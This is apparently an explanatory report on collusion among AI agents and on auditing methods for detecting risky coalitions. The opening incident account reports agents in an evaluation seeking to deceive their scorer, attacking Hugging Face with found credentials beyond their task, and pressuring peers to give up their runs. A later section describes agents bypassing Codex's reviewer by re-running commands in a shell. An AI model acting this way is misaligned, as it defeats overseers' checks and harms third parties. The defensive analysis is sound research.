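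On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

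Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

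On 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hoped its private data would show them how the scorer worked. Once the attack made progress the next day, more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board quickly joined. About 700 agents took part in total, and at its peak the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the board's traffic.

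Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts very rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use the stolen access. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

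Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Roles, assignments and a handover

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder noted in its reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". It compressed its notes into a file and posted them in pieces. The newcomer read them and skipped an inspection marked as already done. The project could therefore continue after the founder's budget ran out, which matters for how designers set such limits.

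The successor became the board's main organiser. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and then sent out hundreds of assignments. These made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It put some agents in charge of a line of work and made others recruiters. Agents that took on a task often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators took over, and agents specialised in separate parts of the operation.

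An official delegation graph of the evaluation would have shown an arrow from OpenAI to each of tens of thousands of agents, and no arrows between agents. But the agents set up a second structure of assignments among themselves, which the graph would not have shown.

They also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other attempts went badly, as when one agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

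On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

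Some of the board's experiments were likely to end or ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scoring process to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent itself gained nothing from this, and a mistake could make it fail its task.

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them, sometimes insistently, to volunteer for experiments. When one agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it appears to have decided to go ahead. In another case, an agent tried a dangerous step at a second agent's urging and never posted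 again. The others waited, concluded that its loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

These agents often believed they had little to lose. Many had already seen the flag, which they thought would disqualify them, and many had nearly used up their budgets. Under those conditions, even an agent that cares only about its own score might volunteer. Self-interest explains one case less well, in which an agent with a very large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance but called the sacrifice "rational" after others pressed it.

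In one counterexample, the agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the information.

Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, and most agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain part of this behavior. Testing that explanation was outside the investigation's scope.

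### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on the seven questions with them. It could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that the investigators could not question.

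The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). People could not read them all in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were, and they cannot rule out deliberate deception. The totals for agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of individual agents, because the investigators traced nearly all of a sample of messages to the runs that produced them.

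OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 took part in the board. The share that joined the attack is a share of those 1,200, which had found the board and were already cooperating there. It doesn't show how often the model would join an attack in general, let alone when doing ordinary office work.

OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test isolated agents. If an agent with an impossible task had been properly isolated, it could still have revealed that it would cheat. But it could not have recruited anyone or handed its notes to a successor, and it would have had no reason to run an experiment whose result only others would see.

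## Which groups of agents could do together what none may do alone?

The head of purchasing can answer this question for her five agents using a list of their permissions. She writes down an outcome, such as "an invented supplier receives money", and checks whether each possible group could bring it about if all its members tried. Five agents form 31 groups, counting single agents, and seven of those groups can pay an invented supplier.

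Four of the seven groups contain more payment agents than the scheme needs. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can produce an outcome but couldn't if any one member dropped out. The invented supplier scheme has three, each made up of the record agent, the approval agent and one payment agent. The head of purchasing needs to write down only these three, because any larger group that contains one of them can also produce the outcome, even if the extra members do nothing.

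The coalitions change with the exact wording of the outcome.

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| An invented supplier receives money | Record agent, approval agent, any one payment agent | 3 |
| An invented supplier receives 2,000 in a day | Record agent, approval agent, any two payment agents | 3 |
| An invented supplier receives 3,000 in a day | All five agents | 1 |
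| A registered supplier receives money for a false invoice | Approval agent, any one payment agent | 3 |

### When an honest agent does the colluders' work

These coalitions are based on the assumption that an agent contributes only if it is colluding. Suppose instead that the payment agents are honest and pay any approved invoice from a registered supplier, as their instructions require. The record agent and the approval agent can then get an invented supplier paid without any payment agent knowing about the scheme. They can also take the full 3,000 a day, because all three payment agents will pay the approved invoices.

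If the approval agent is equally trusting and approves every invoice from a registered supplier, the record agent can act alone by registering the supplier and sending an invoice to the shared inbox. The department still formally has separation of duty, but one dishonest agent can defeat it.

In all these cases the payment needs actions from three agents. How many of them must collude depends on how the honest ones respond to inputs that look normal, which a list of permissions doesn't show. A cautious auditor should therefore assume that colluders can use any other agent as a tool unless it checks something they can't fake.

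### A test for any group

Checking every group by hand works for five agents but not for twenty. Spera avoids this by working with capabilities instead of agents. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together let a system reach something forbidden, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. Under his coalition safety criterion, a group of agents that are each safe alone is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set.

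If the pool contains a minimal unsafe set, the group can reach the forbidden outcome, because adding capabilities never makes an outcome unreachable in this model. Conversely, if the pool is unsafe, an auditor can discard capabilities one at a time, keeping the rest unsafe, until no more can be discarded. The remaining capabilities form a minimal unsafe set.

In the purchasing department, adding suppliers, approving invoices and making payments together form a minimal unsafe set. (The forbidden capability by itself is trivially another.) Three agents can make payments, so the first set corresponds to three minimal sufficient coalitions of agents. The model doesn't include amounts, so it can't distinguish a loss of 1,000 from one of 3,000.

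A program can check a group of agents by computing the closure of their pooled capabilities, meaning everything those capabilities lead to. For each rule, Spera's algorithm counts the required capabilities that the group still lacks. Each time the group gains a capability, the program lowers the count for every rule that requires it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the program adds that rule's result to the pool. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* requirements per rule, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four requirements each, that is on the order of 21,000 steps.

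If the auditor already has a list of the minimal unsafe sets, she can compare the pool with each set. The computation required grows with the length of the list times the number of capabilities the members hold. A single closure run gives the same yes-or-no answer without a list, so the list is mainly useful when it is short or when she wants to know which capabilities to take away.

Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. The claim looks wrong, because a fast method follows from his own definition. The auditor runs the closure once on the whole set to confirm that it reaches something forbidden, then once with each member left out to confirm that it no longer does. Checking a set of three capabilities therefore takes four runs.

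Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take a lot of computation, because there may be so many of them. If a forbidden outcome takes twenty steps and either of two capabilities is enough for each step, there are at least 2²⁰ (about a million) minimal unsafe sets.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the coNP claim, but its main result is a translation of capability systems into Datalog, a language for querying databases with if-then rules. In Datalog's simplest form, each capability becomes a fact and the purchasing rule becomes "if the group can add suppliers, approve invoices and make payments, it can pay an invented supplier". The paper proves that the translation is exact in both directions. Minimal unsafe sets become what database researchers call minimal witnesses, the smallest collections of facts that support an answer.

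This lets auditors use existing database methods. Some record which facts support each answer, so auditors can see which capabilities led to a verdict of "unsafe". Others update earlier results when a permission changes instead of recomputing everything, and the work this takes depends on the size of the change. The paper's results are theoretical, and it reports no new experiments.

The translation also shows that, in rules of this kind, adding capabilities can only make more outcomes possible. The rules therefore can't express a condition such as "the payment goes through unless a fourth agent objects", so an auditor who wants to account for a watchdog agent's ability to prevent fraud needs a different model.

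### Measurements on three coding assistants

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimal sufficient coalitions in 13 configurations of three coding assistants that people already use: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. A coalition can include the main agent, its sub-agents, a second model that reviews requests, and the human user.

The researchers start from a declared list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a credentials file. Each entry specifies the target, the starting conditions and what counts as completion, but not the method. For example, a software deployment counts as complete only if the running application changes.

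A configuration is a fixed group of settings, such as "ask for approval". While the settings stay the same, agents start and stop, so one configuration can pass through many runtime states. For an outcome *x* and a state *q*, let *M*_q(*x*) be the family of minimal sufficient coalitions. The family for the whole configuration *C* combines those of every state that *C* allows:

*H*_C(*x*) = ⋃_q *M*_q(*x*).

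If this family is empty, the configuration can't produce the outcome. If it contains a coalition with one member, that member has unilateral authority over the outcome. If every coalition has two or more members, the authority is joint. Chen and colleagues take the size of the smallest coalition across all states as the number of parties the configuration requires, so the number is one if the agent can act alone in even a single state.

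The table shows how many outcomes require each number of parties. The user approves requests in Codex's Ask mode, and a reviewing model approves them in Auto mode. Gemini's Yolo mode rarely prompts the user.

| Configuration | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Not possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
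| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |

The settings' names are a poor guide to these numbers. In Codex, Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, but with that setting the main agent can produce all 599 alone. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary editing tool, yet it allows the same outcomes as Build mode because the agent can still change files by running shell commands. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

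Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks either. A sub-agent started by Codex has the same authority as the main agent, so starting one adds another agent that can act alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, and they call it authority separation when the new party's contribution becomes necessary. The three payment agents in the purchasing department are replicas. A fourth would create another minimal sufficient coalition without making the fraud any harder.

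They also score each party by averaging 1/*d* over all the outcomes, where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the party. Outcomes it can't help produce count as zero. In Codex's Ask mode, the main agent scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. In the invented supplier scheme, all five purchasing agents would score 1/3, although the scheme requires the record agent but not any particular payment agent. A designer therefore can't tell from the score whose permissions to cut.

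Agents can avoid some approvals. Codex can send a forced deletion for review, but an agent can start a permitted shell and enter the same command there, where Codex doesn't check it again. This lets the agent delete files inside the working folder without the reviewer. Outside that folder, a sandbox (a barrier that limits what a running program can reach) still stops the deletion, so the agent still needs the reviewer. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, and a similar trick there lets an agent act without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues reported these findings privately on 25 September 2026 and don't claim that the developers have confirmed them.

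The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so the table shows where an approval is necessary but not how hard it is to get. They count every reviewer as a separate party, even a careless one, and note that people accept most permission prompts. A user who accepts everything is in the same position as the honest payment agent, so the 279 outcomes that need two parties in Ask mode would need only one colluder. In Auto mode, the reviewing model can produce 134 of the outcomes by itself.

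### Permissions that change as agents act

Spera's model has a fixed set of capabilities and rules. In many computer systems, however, users can pass rights on and create new files and programs, which hold rights of their own. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes such a system with a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might access, and each cell lists the rights it has over that thing. A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the table. For example, a file's owner can use a command to let another program read the file.

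They ask whether a right can leak, meaning that some sequence of commands could give it to a party that should not have it. They prove that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system of this kind. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, though they admit that such systems are not very realistic. Their theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or even finding an algorithm for a whole class of systems.

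The general problem is so hard because new parties and files can be created. If none can be, the table can take only finitely many forms, and a program could in principle search them all. The purchasing department, with five agents and fixed grants, is one of these easier cases, but a team whose agents can start sub-agents without limit and write new permissions for them may not be.

Chen and colleagues handle an unlimited number of sub-agents by sorting them into finitely many classes. They prove that some finite set of runtime states is enough to compute their measures for the whole configuration exactly. The proof doesn't identify this set, so auditors have to find it by examining the software. To extend the result to individual agents' scores, Chen and colleagues must also assume that agents of the same class have opportunities of the same size.

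Stricter rules for passing on rights make it much easier to decide whether a right can spread from one party to another. In the take-grant model, a party with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a party with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Parties can also create new objects and give up rights. Algorithms can decide whether a right can spread under these rules in time proportional to the size of the graph of parties, objects and rights.

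Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, works out how many conspirators the transfer needs, counting every party that must apply at least one rule. Suppose agent *s* may read a payroll file, agent *p* may not, and a third agent *m* may stand between them.

| Rights at the start | How *p* gets to read the file | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| *p* can take from *s* | *p* copies the right from *s* | *p* |
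| *p* can take from *m*, and *s* can grant to *m* | *s* gives the right to *m*, and *p* copies it | *p*, *s* |
| *p* and *s* can both take from *m* | *m* creates a shared object, *s* leaves the right there, and *p* collects it | *p*, *s*, *m* |

Snyder calculates these numbers from the graph alone. A party's reach is itself and everything it can take from or grant to, directly or through a chain of take rights. He finds the smallest number of parties whose reaches together cover the path between *p* and *s*. He then adds one for every go-between that both its neighbours can only take from, or both can only grant to, with a similar rule for the ends of the path. In the last row, the reaches of *p* and *s* cover the path, and *m* is a go-between of this kind, so the total is three.

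His analysis of theft also assumes that the owner of the stolen right never hands over that right, but could be tricked into assisting in other ways. An owner who assists still counts as a conspirator, so by this method the payment to the invented supplier would need three conspirators even if the payment agent were honest.

Agents can do harm with a file's contents without holding a right to the file. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) therefore calculates how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information. He applies the result to a network to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

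Separation of duty requires the same calculation. A designer who wants a sensitive task to need at least *k* agents must show that no group of *k* − 1 holds all the permissions it requires. In the purchasing department, checking the ten pairs shows that a scheme with an invented supplier needs at least three agents. Checking one group takes a single closure run, but with 100 agents and *k* = 10, there are about 1.9 trillion groups of nine. Finding the smallest capable group is in general the set cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

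Permissions alone may not be enough to identify these groups either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, separation of duties can depend on what has already happened in a task. If an agent may approve invoices and pay them, but never both for the same invoice, someone looking only at its permissions would wrongly conclude that it can do both steps alone.

### Communication and missing outcomes

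None of these methods accounts for whether a group's members could arrange to act together. Spera pools the capabilities of any agents in the same coalition, and Snyder assumes full cooperation except for his restriction on owners. In Harrison and colleagues' model, anyone may issue any permitted command in any order. Chen and colleagues count a group if the system's rules allow it to succeed. Separation of duty likewise counts *k* agents whether or not they can exchange a message.

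The results therefore describe the worst case and will include some groups that have no practical way to collude. Mapping which agents can influence one another can narrow the results, but agents may need very little contact to collude. In the purchasing department, each agent can already learn everything it needs to do its part from the register and the approvals.

An incomplete model errs in the opposite direction, by understating what agents can do together. If Chen and colleagues missed a way to produce one of their 599 outcomes, the true number of possible outcomes can only be higher than they report, and the number of parties needed for a given outcome can only be lower. A rule missing from Spera's model could make a "safe" verdict wrong, but not an "unsafe" one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details they had found, which would not have appeared in a list of the permissions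 OpenAI gave them.

The calculation covers only the outcomes on the list. If the head of purchasing had asked only about invented suppliers, she would have concluded that misusing the account takes three agents. But two are enough to pay a false invoice from a registered supplier, and the approval agent can do it alone if the payment agents pay anything that has an approval.

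## How can permissions and communication links flag a risky group?

To narrow down the groups found from permissions alone, an auditor can draw an influence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another when the first can affect what the second reads or is told. She then looks for groups whose members have both the permissions to do something harmful and the links to coordinate it.

### Where the arrows come from

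To draw the graph, the auditor needs the delegation records, the access rules, a list of shared files and queues, and the settings that determine which agents can message each other. If one agent can write to a file and another can read it, she draws an arrow from the writer to the reader. For a delegation, she usually draws arrows in both directions, because the sub-agent reads its instructions and the orchestrator reads the result.

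In the purchasing department, the agents influence each other through three shared resources.

| Shared resource | Agents that can write to it | Agents that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | Record agent | Approval agent |
| Invoice inbox | All five | Approval agent |
| Approvals | Approval agent | Three payment agents |

The influence graph therefore has seven arrows, four to the approval agent and three from it to the payment agents. None of them appears in the delegation graph, where every arrow starts at the head of purchasing.

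Delegation records go out of date quickly when agents start and stop all day. *Overlaying Governance* deals with this by storing each delegation in the same graph as the organisation's access rules, such as "Alice may view this folder". When Alice gives an agent a task, the software adds an entry that names the agent as her delegate until a set time. It also opens a session that marks the agent as active, and ties that session to a part of the organisation, such as the web department.

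The agent may view a folder only if a chain of valid delegations links the agent to a person who may view that folder, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers it. If the delegation expires or the session ends, the next check fails. The paper proves that no agent can pass a check without meeting both conditions, but this helps only if every access goes through the check. In tests on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 entries, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The mean check time was up to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents.

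An auditor can use this graph to find which agents currently have access to a given file, but the graph doesn't show what agents can achieve by influencing each other. In one of the paper's examples, a planning agent delegates reading documents to one sub-agent and changing the code to another. If a document contains a malicious instruction to release the code, the reading agent can't carry it out, but it can repeat the instruction in its summary. The planning agent may then pass the instruction on to the coding agent, which has the necessary access, so every check would succeed.

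### Measuring the distance between two actions

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) combines permissions and influence in one test that a program can run before the agents start work. The test begins with a tree of the organisation's resources. The root, at depth 0, is the whole company. Below it are divisions, departments and teams, with individual files, queues and accounts at the ends of the branches.

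The distance between two resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is at depth *D*, the basic distance is 1/2^(2*D* + 1), so each additional level of depth divides it by four.

| Smallest unit containing both resources | Depth | Basic distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company | 0 | 1/2 |
| Division | 1 | 1/8 |
| Department | 2 | 1/32 |
| Team | 3 | 1/128 |

Each resource also has a multiplier *F* between 1 and 2. It is higher for resources where confidentiality or integrity matters more, and it takes into account labels on every unit above the resource in the tree. The distance between actions *a* and *b* uses the larger of their resources' multipliers:

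*d*(*a*, *b*) = max(*F*(*a*), *F*(*b*)) × 1/2^(2*D* + 1).

Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. The multiplier can at most double a distance, so it can rank pairs at the same level of the tree but never places two resources in one department further apart than two in different departments.

Parisel calls this distance a blast radius, but it measures only how far apart resources are in the organisation and how sensitive they are, not what an agent does with them. Parisel acknowledges that the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero.

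### When an influence counts

Two agents *U* and *V* meet if *U* can write to a resource that *V* can read, or if they have a direct message channel. Parisel treats every direct channel as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks can send back a result containing instructions.

For agents that meet, the influence potential Φ(*U* → *V*) measures how far apart their permissions are:

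- If they meet through a shared resource, it is the largest *d*(*a*, *b*) between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read.
- If they meet through a direct channel, it is the largest *d*(*a*, *b*) between any action of *U* and any action of *V*.
- If both apply, it is the larger of the two values.

The program draws an arrow from *U* to *V* if they meet and Φ(*U* → *V*) ≥ θ, where the organisation's security team chooses the threshold θ. A lower threshold keeps more arrows, and at θ = 0 every meeting produces one.

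With *n* agents and at most *m* actions each, the program compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions, so the running time is O(*n*²*m*²). For 100 agents with 50 actions each, that is 24.75 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Finding which agents can reach which others by following arrows takes O(*n*³) steps.

### Three patterns that trigger a flag

An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is deliberately pessimistic, since an agent that can influence another may not be able to make it do whatever it wants.

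The security team also specifies which approvals release which resources, and which domains must stay separate, such as payroll and production servers. The program then flags a group if it contains two different agents, *U* and *V*, that fit any of these patterns:

| Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|
| Authorization composition | *U* can approve *V*'s access to something, and *U* can reach *V* |
| Decision manipulation | *U* can approve *V*'s access to something, and *V* can reach *U* |
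| Cross-domain composition | *U* can reach *V*, *U*'s effective autonomy includes an action in one domain, and *V*'s includes an action in another domain that must stay separate from it |

Every pattern involves just two agents, so the program only has to check pairs, not the trillions of groups that an auditor might otherwise have to examine. Any larger group that contains a flagged pair also counts as flagged. The program reports the pair that triggered the flag and the connected set of agents around it, but it doesn't identify the minimal set of agents that a particular fraud would need.

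Parisel uses the example of a fictional company with ten agents. One agent can write to two Finance resources, the wire transfer system and a queue of signing authorizations. Another can read that queue and Engineering's release manifest. An entry in the queue can authorize access to the manifest.

The two agents meet at the queue. Finance and Engineering are departments of the same division, at depth 1, so the basic distance between their resources is 1/8. The multiplier is 1.75, which gives

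Φ = 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

The threshold in the example is also 0.21875, so the program draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. The first agent can therefore both influence the second agent and approve its access, and the program flags the pair for authorization composition.

Checking each agent separately would have missed this. Parisel also requires that no two actions in a single agent's effective autonomy be more than 0.5 apart. Both agents are within this limit, since neither has actions more than 0.21875 apart. Another agent in the example exceeds the limit because it has permissions in two divisions, but it meets no other agent, so it triggers no collusion flag.

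Parisel set the threshold exactly equal to the distance between Finance and Engineering, so raising it to 0.22 would remove the arrow and therefore the flag. Choosing a threshold means deciding which boundaries inside the company matter.

### Fraud within one department

If two agents act only in Finance, their influence potential is at most 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.0547, with the multiplier of 1.75, and 0.0625 with the maximum multiplier of 2. Both values are far below 0.21875, so the program draws no arrow between the agents and can't flag them as a pair. If the purchasing department is part of Finance, the test doesn't flag it, even though three of its agents can pay an invented supplier.

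Parisel's own example of decision manipulation has the same weakness. Within Finance, a requesting agent writes to a review queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and can release what the first agent requested. The program flags the pair only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, which raises the influence potential to 0.21875. If an administrator removed that permission, the potential would fall to 0.0547 and the flag would disappear, even though the requesting agent could still influence the decision as before.

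Lowering the threshold causes false alarms. Once it is low enough to retain arrows between agents in the same department, an ordinary approval process meets the conditions for a flag, because an approver has to read requests and other agents have to read its decisions. In the purchasing department, the approval agent's job is to authorise payments and pass its decisions to the payment agents. The head of purchasing would get a warning about authorization composition even if nothing was wrong with this arrangement.

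Parisel's test is meant to catch influence across organisational boundaries, while ordinary permission reviews and other local controls cover the shared resource itself. A company can use the test for that purpose. But a few agents working closely together can produce false invoices or invent suppliers, so the company would need a separate check for these frauds, such as a search for groups of agents that could make a false payment.

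### Unnecessary warnings and missing links

Cross-domain composition can flag a pair of agents even when one of them already combines the two domains by itself. Suppose one agent posts exchange rates to a file, and the agent that reads the file has access to both payroll and the production servers. The program flags the pair because the first agent's effective autonomy includes everything the second can do. Parisel acknowledges this and intends the pattern as a cautious screen.

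The same pattern can also miss a group that combines separate information. Suppose one agent reads payroll data and another reads medical records, and both write summaries to a folder outside those domains. A third agent reads the folder and can then match people's salaries to their illnesses. Arrows lead from the first two agents to the third, but neither of the first two can reach the other, and the third has no permission in either domain. No pair therefore meets the condition for cross-domain composition.

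More seriously, the graph contains only recorded channels. For example, a graph based on OpenAI's plan for its evaluation would have left out the message board where the agents organised their attack on Hugging Face. The graph also leaves out time and the state of a task, so it can't represent an approval that has expired or a rule that applies only once a payment has begun.

An auditor who doesn't trust the list of channels can assume that every agent can message every other. If the threshold is low enough to keep all those arrows in the influence graph, each agent's effective autonomy becomes the pool of everyone's permissions, and the graph excludes no one. The purchasing department is already close to this, because any agent can write to the inbox and so influence the approval agent, which in turn influences the payment agents. The graph helps narrow down groups only where the auditor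 has good evidence that a channel is absent, such as a network block she has tested.

Parisel doesn't test the method in a real organisation, so its rates of false alarms and missed groups are unknown. The paper also gives no bound on a coalition's total reach, so a head of purchasing who receives a flag learns that two agents deserve a closer look, but not whether they could take 1,000 or 100,000.

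### Experience with Android apps

Researchers have measured error rates for a similar method on Android phones. Android runs each app in its own sandbox and requires it to declare the permissions it needs, but apps can send each other data. If one app has permission to read the user's contacts and another has permission to use the internet, together they can send the contacts to a stranger, even though neither could alone.

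*Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that lists each app's permissions and the channels through which it can send or receive data. The program then applies simple rules. For example, it flags two apps for possible information theft if one can read sensitive information, the other can send information off the phone, and the first can pass data to the second.

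The researchers tested the rules on apps they had written, some of which colluded. Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016) tried similar rules in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*. They also tried a statistical method that scores a set of apps by how many sensitive permissions they have, then checks whether the apps can communicate with each other.

| Method and test set | Colluding cases found | Harmless cases flagged |
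|---|---:|---:|
| Rules, 11 apps (Blasco and colleagues) | All 3 groups | 8 |
| Rules, 14 apps (Asăvoae and colleagues) | All 4 groups | 8 |
| Statistical method, the same 14 apps | 2 of 4 groups | 5 |
| Statistical method, 240 pairs of apps | 114 of 120 pairs | 7 of 120 pairs |

The rules missed no colluding apps, but the test apps communicated only through channels the rules covered. Many of the false alarms involved a document viewer and an app for sharing information, which exchanged data for ordinary reasons. The statistical method missed one colluding pair because its software did not account for the channel the apps were using. It missed another because the apps' permissions looked too harmless.

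The result for the 240 pairs looks much better, with 94% of the flagged pairs colluding. However, Asăvoae and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on those same pairs, and they warn that the sample may have favoured their method. Half of the pairs in the sample colluded, which is far more than one would expect in an app store. If only ten in 100,000 pairs colluded, the same error rates would produce about 5,800 false alarms and nine or ten correct warnings. Collusion among a company's agents may also be rare, in which case most flags would be false alarms even if the test rarely misjudged a pair.

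A communication link between two apps is weak evidence that they are colluding. Asăvoae and colleagues cite a study in which 84.4% of non-colluding apps could communicate with others through Android's standard messages. *On the Need of Precise Inter-App ICC* (Elish, Yao and Ryder, 2015) reports that XManDroid, an earlier tool that looked for risky combinations of permissions while apps were running, produced many false alarms.

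Blasco and colleagues then ran their rules on 50,174 real apps. Up to 40% of them could both read from and write to the phone's shared storage. The program couldn't tell which files they used, so it would have treated all of these apps as linked. The researchers therefore stopped counting shared storage as a channel, although this meant the program would miss any apps that colluded through a file there. They also excluded more than 1,100 types of common or system messages. After these changes, at least 70% of apps in each category, from clean to malicious, showed no potential to collude over the user's accounts, text messages or contacts.

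An auditor of AI agents has the same difficulty with a shared inbox or a team folder. Counting it as a channel may link nearly every agent, but if she leaves it out, agents can use it unnoticed. Recording which files each agent opens would help. Blasco and colleagues left the equivalent step for Android to future work.

### How a flag led to a real case

The search of real apps uncovered a case of collusion, which Blasco and colleagues believed was the first found outside a laboratory. The apps all contained MoPlus, a software library from the Chinese company Baidu that security researchers already knew to be malicious. The library could take commands from a remote server, for example to collect the user's location or add contacts. What it could do on a phone depended on the permissions of the app that contained it.

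The copies of MoPlus on a phone coordinated to get around this limit. Each copy calculated a priority, which was higher if its app could read the contact list or was part of the phone's original system, and saved it in a file the other apps could read. The copies then compared priorities and started the remote-control service in the app with the highest one. Blasco's team discovered this by manually reviewing apps the program had flagged as possible colluding pairs.

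The apps were choosing the member with the most permissions to act for the group, not splitting a theft between them as the rules describe. The flag was still useful because it led the researchers to a channel they could inspect. The collusion came from the shared library, and developers who included that library in their apps may not have known about the collusion. Copies of one model, or agents that share a tool, could likewise have a common source of coordination that doesn't show in their individual permissions.

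Detection also depends on which channels a tool checks. DIALDroid, another tool for finding risky communication between apps, was tested on more than 110,000 apps. But according to the survey *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016), it covers only intents, Android's standard messages, and misses the risks from other channels. The MoPlus apps shared their priorities through preference files, which a tool limited to intents doesn't examine.

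### Following the data after a flag

Researchers reduced false alarms on Android by tracing what apps did with the data they received. In *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, Yao found that data-flow analysis gave about a quarter as many warnings as permission-based analysis across 197 pairs of real apps. Fewer warnings take less work to review, but the lower count alone doesn't show that the remaining ones are correct.

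Asăvoae and colleagues show how such an analysis can distinguish between two pairs of apps that the rules both flag. In each pair, one app reads the phone's location and broadcasts it, and the other receives it. The receiving app in the first pair publishes the location on the internet, while the one in the second pair publishes something else. The rules flag both pairs because their permissions and channels would allow a theft. By following the data through the code, the researchers correctly identified only the first pair as colluding. They had to translate the code by hand, so this was a demonstration on small apps rather than a tool ready for an app store.

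This second step is much harder with language models. In an ordinary app, an analyst can often follow a value from one instruction to the next and see that it never reaches the internet. Once an agent has read a payroll figure, the figure may affect any text it writes afterwards, and no line of code shows whether it did. A cautious analysis would have to treat all of the agent's later messages as possible leaks, which would bring back most of the false alarms. An auditor therefore needs evidence of what the members of a flagged group wrote and did to find out whether they colluded.

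## How can actual collusion be told from permitted cooperation?

Suppose the record agent, the approval agent and a payment agent have just paid a supplier that doesn't exist. The head of purchasing knows from their permissions that the three could make such a payment together, but she doesn't know whether they colluded or a fraudster fooled them. To find out, she can look at the outcome and the agents' messages. If she runs the models on her own machines, she can also examine what happens inside them as they write.

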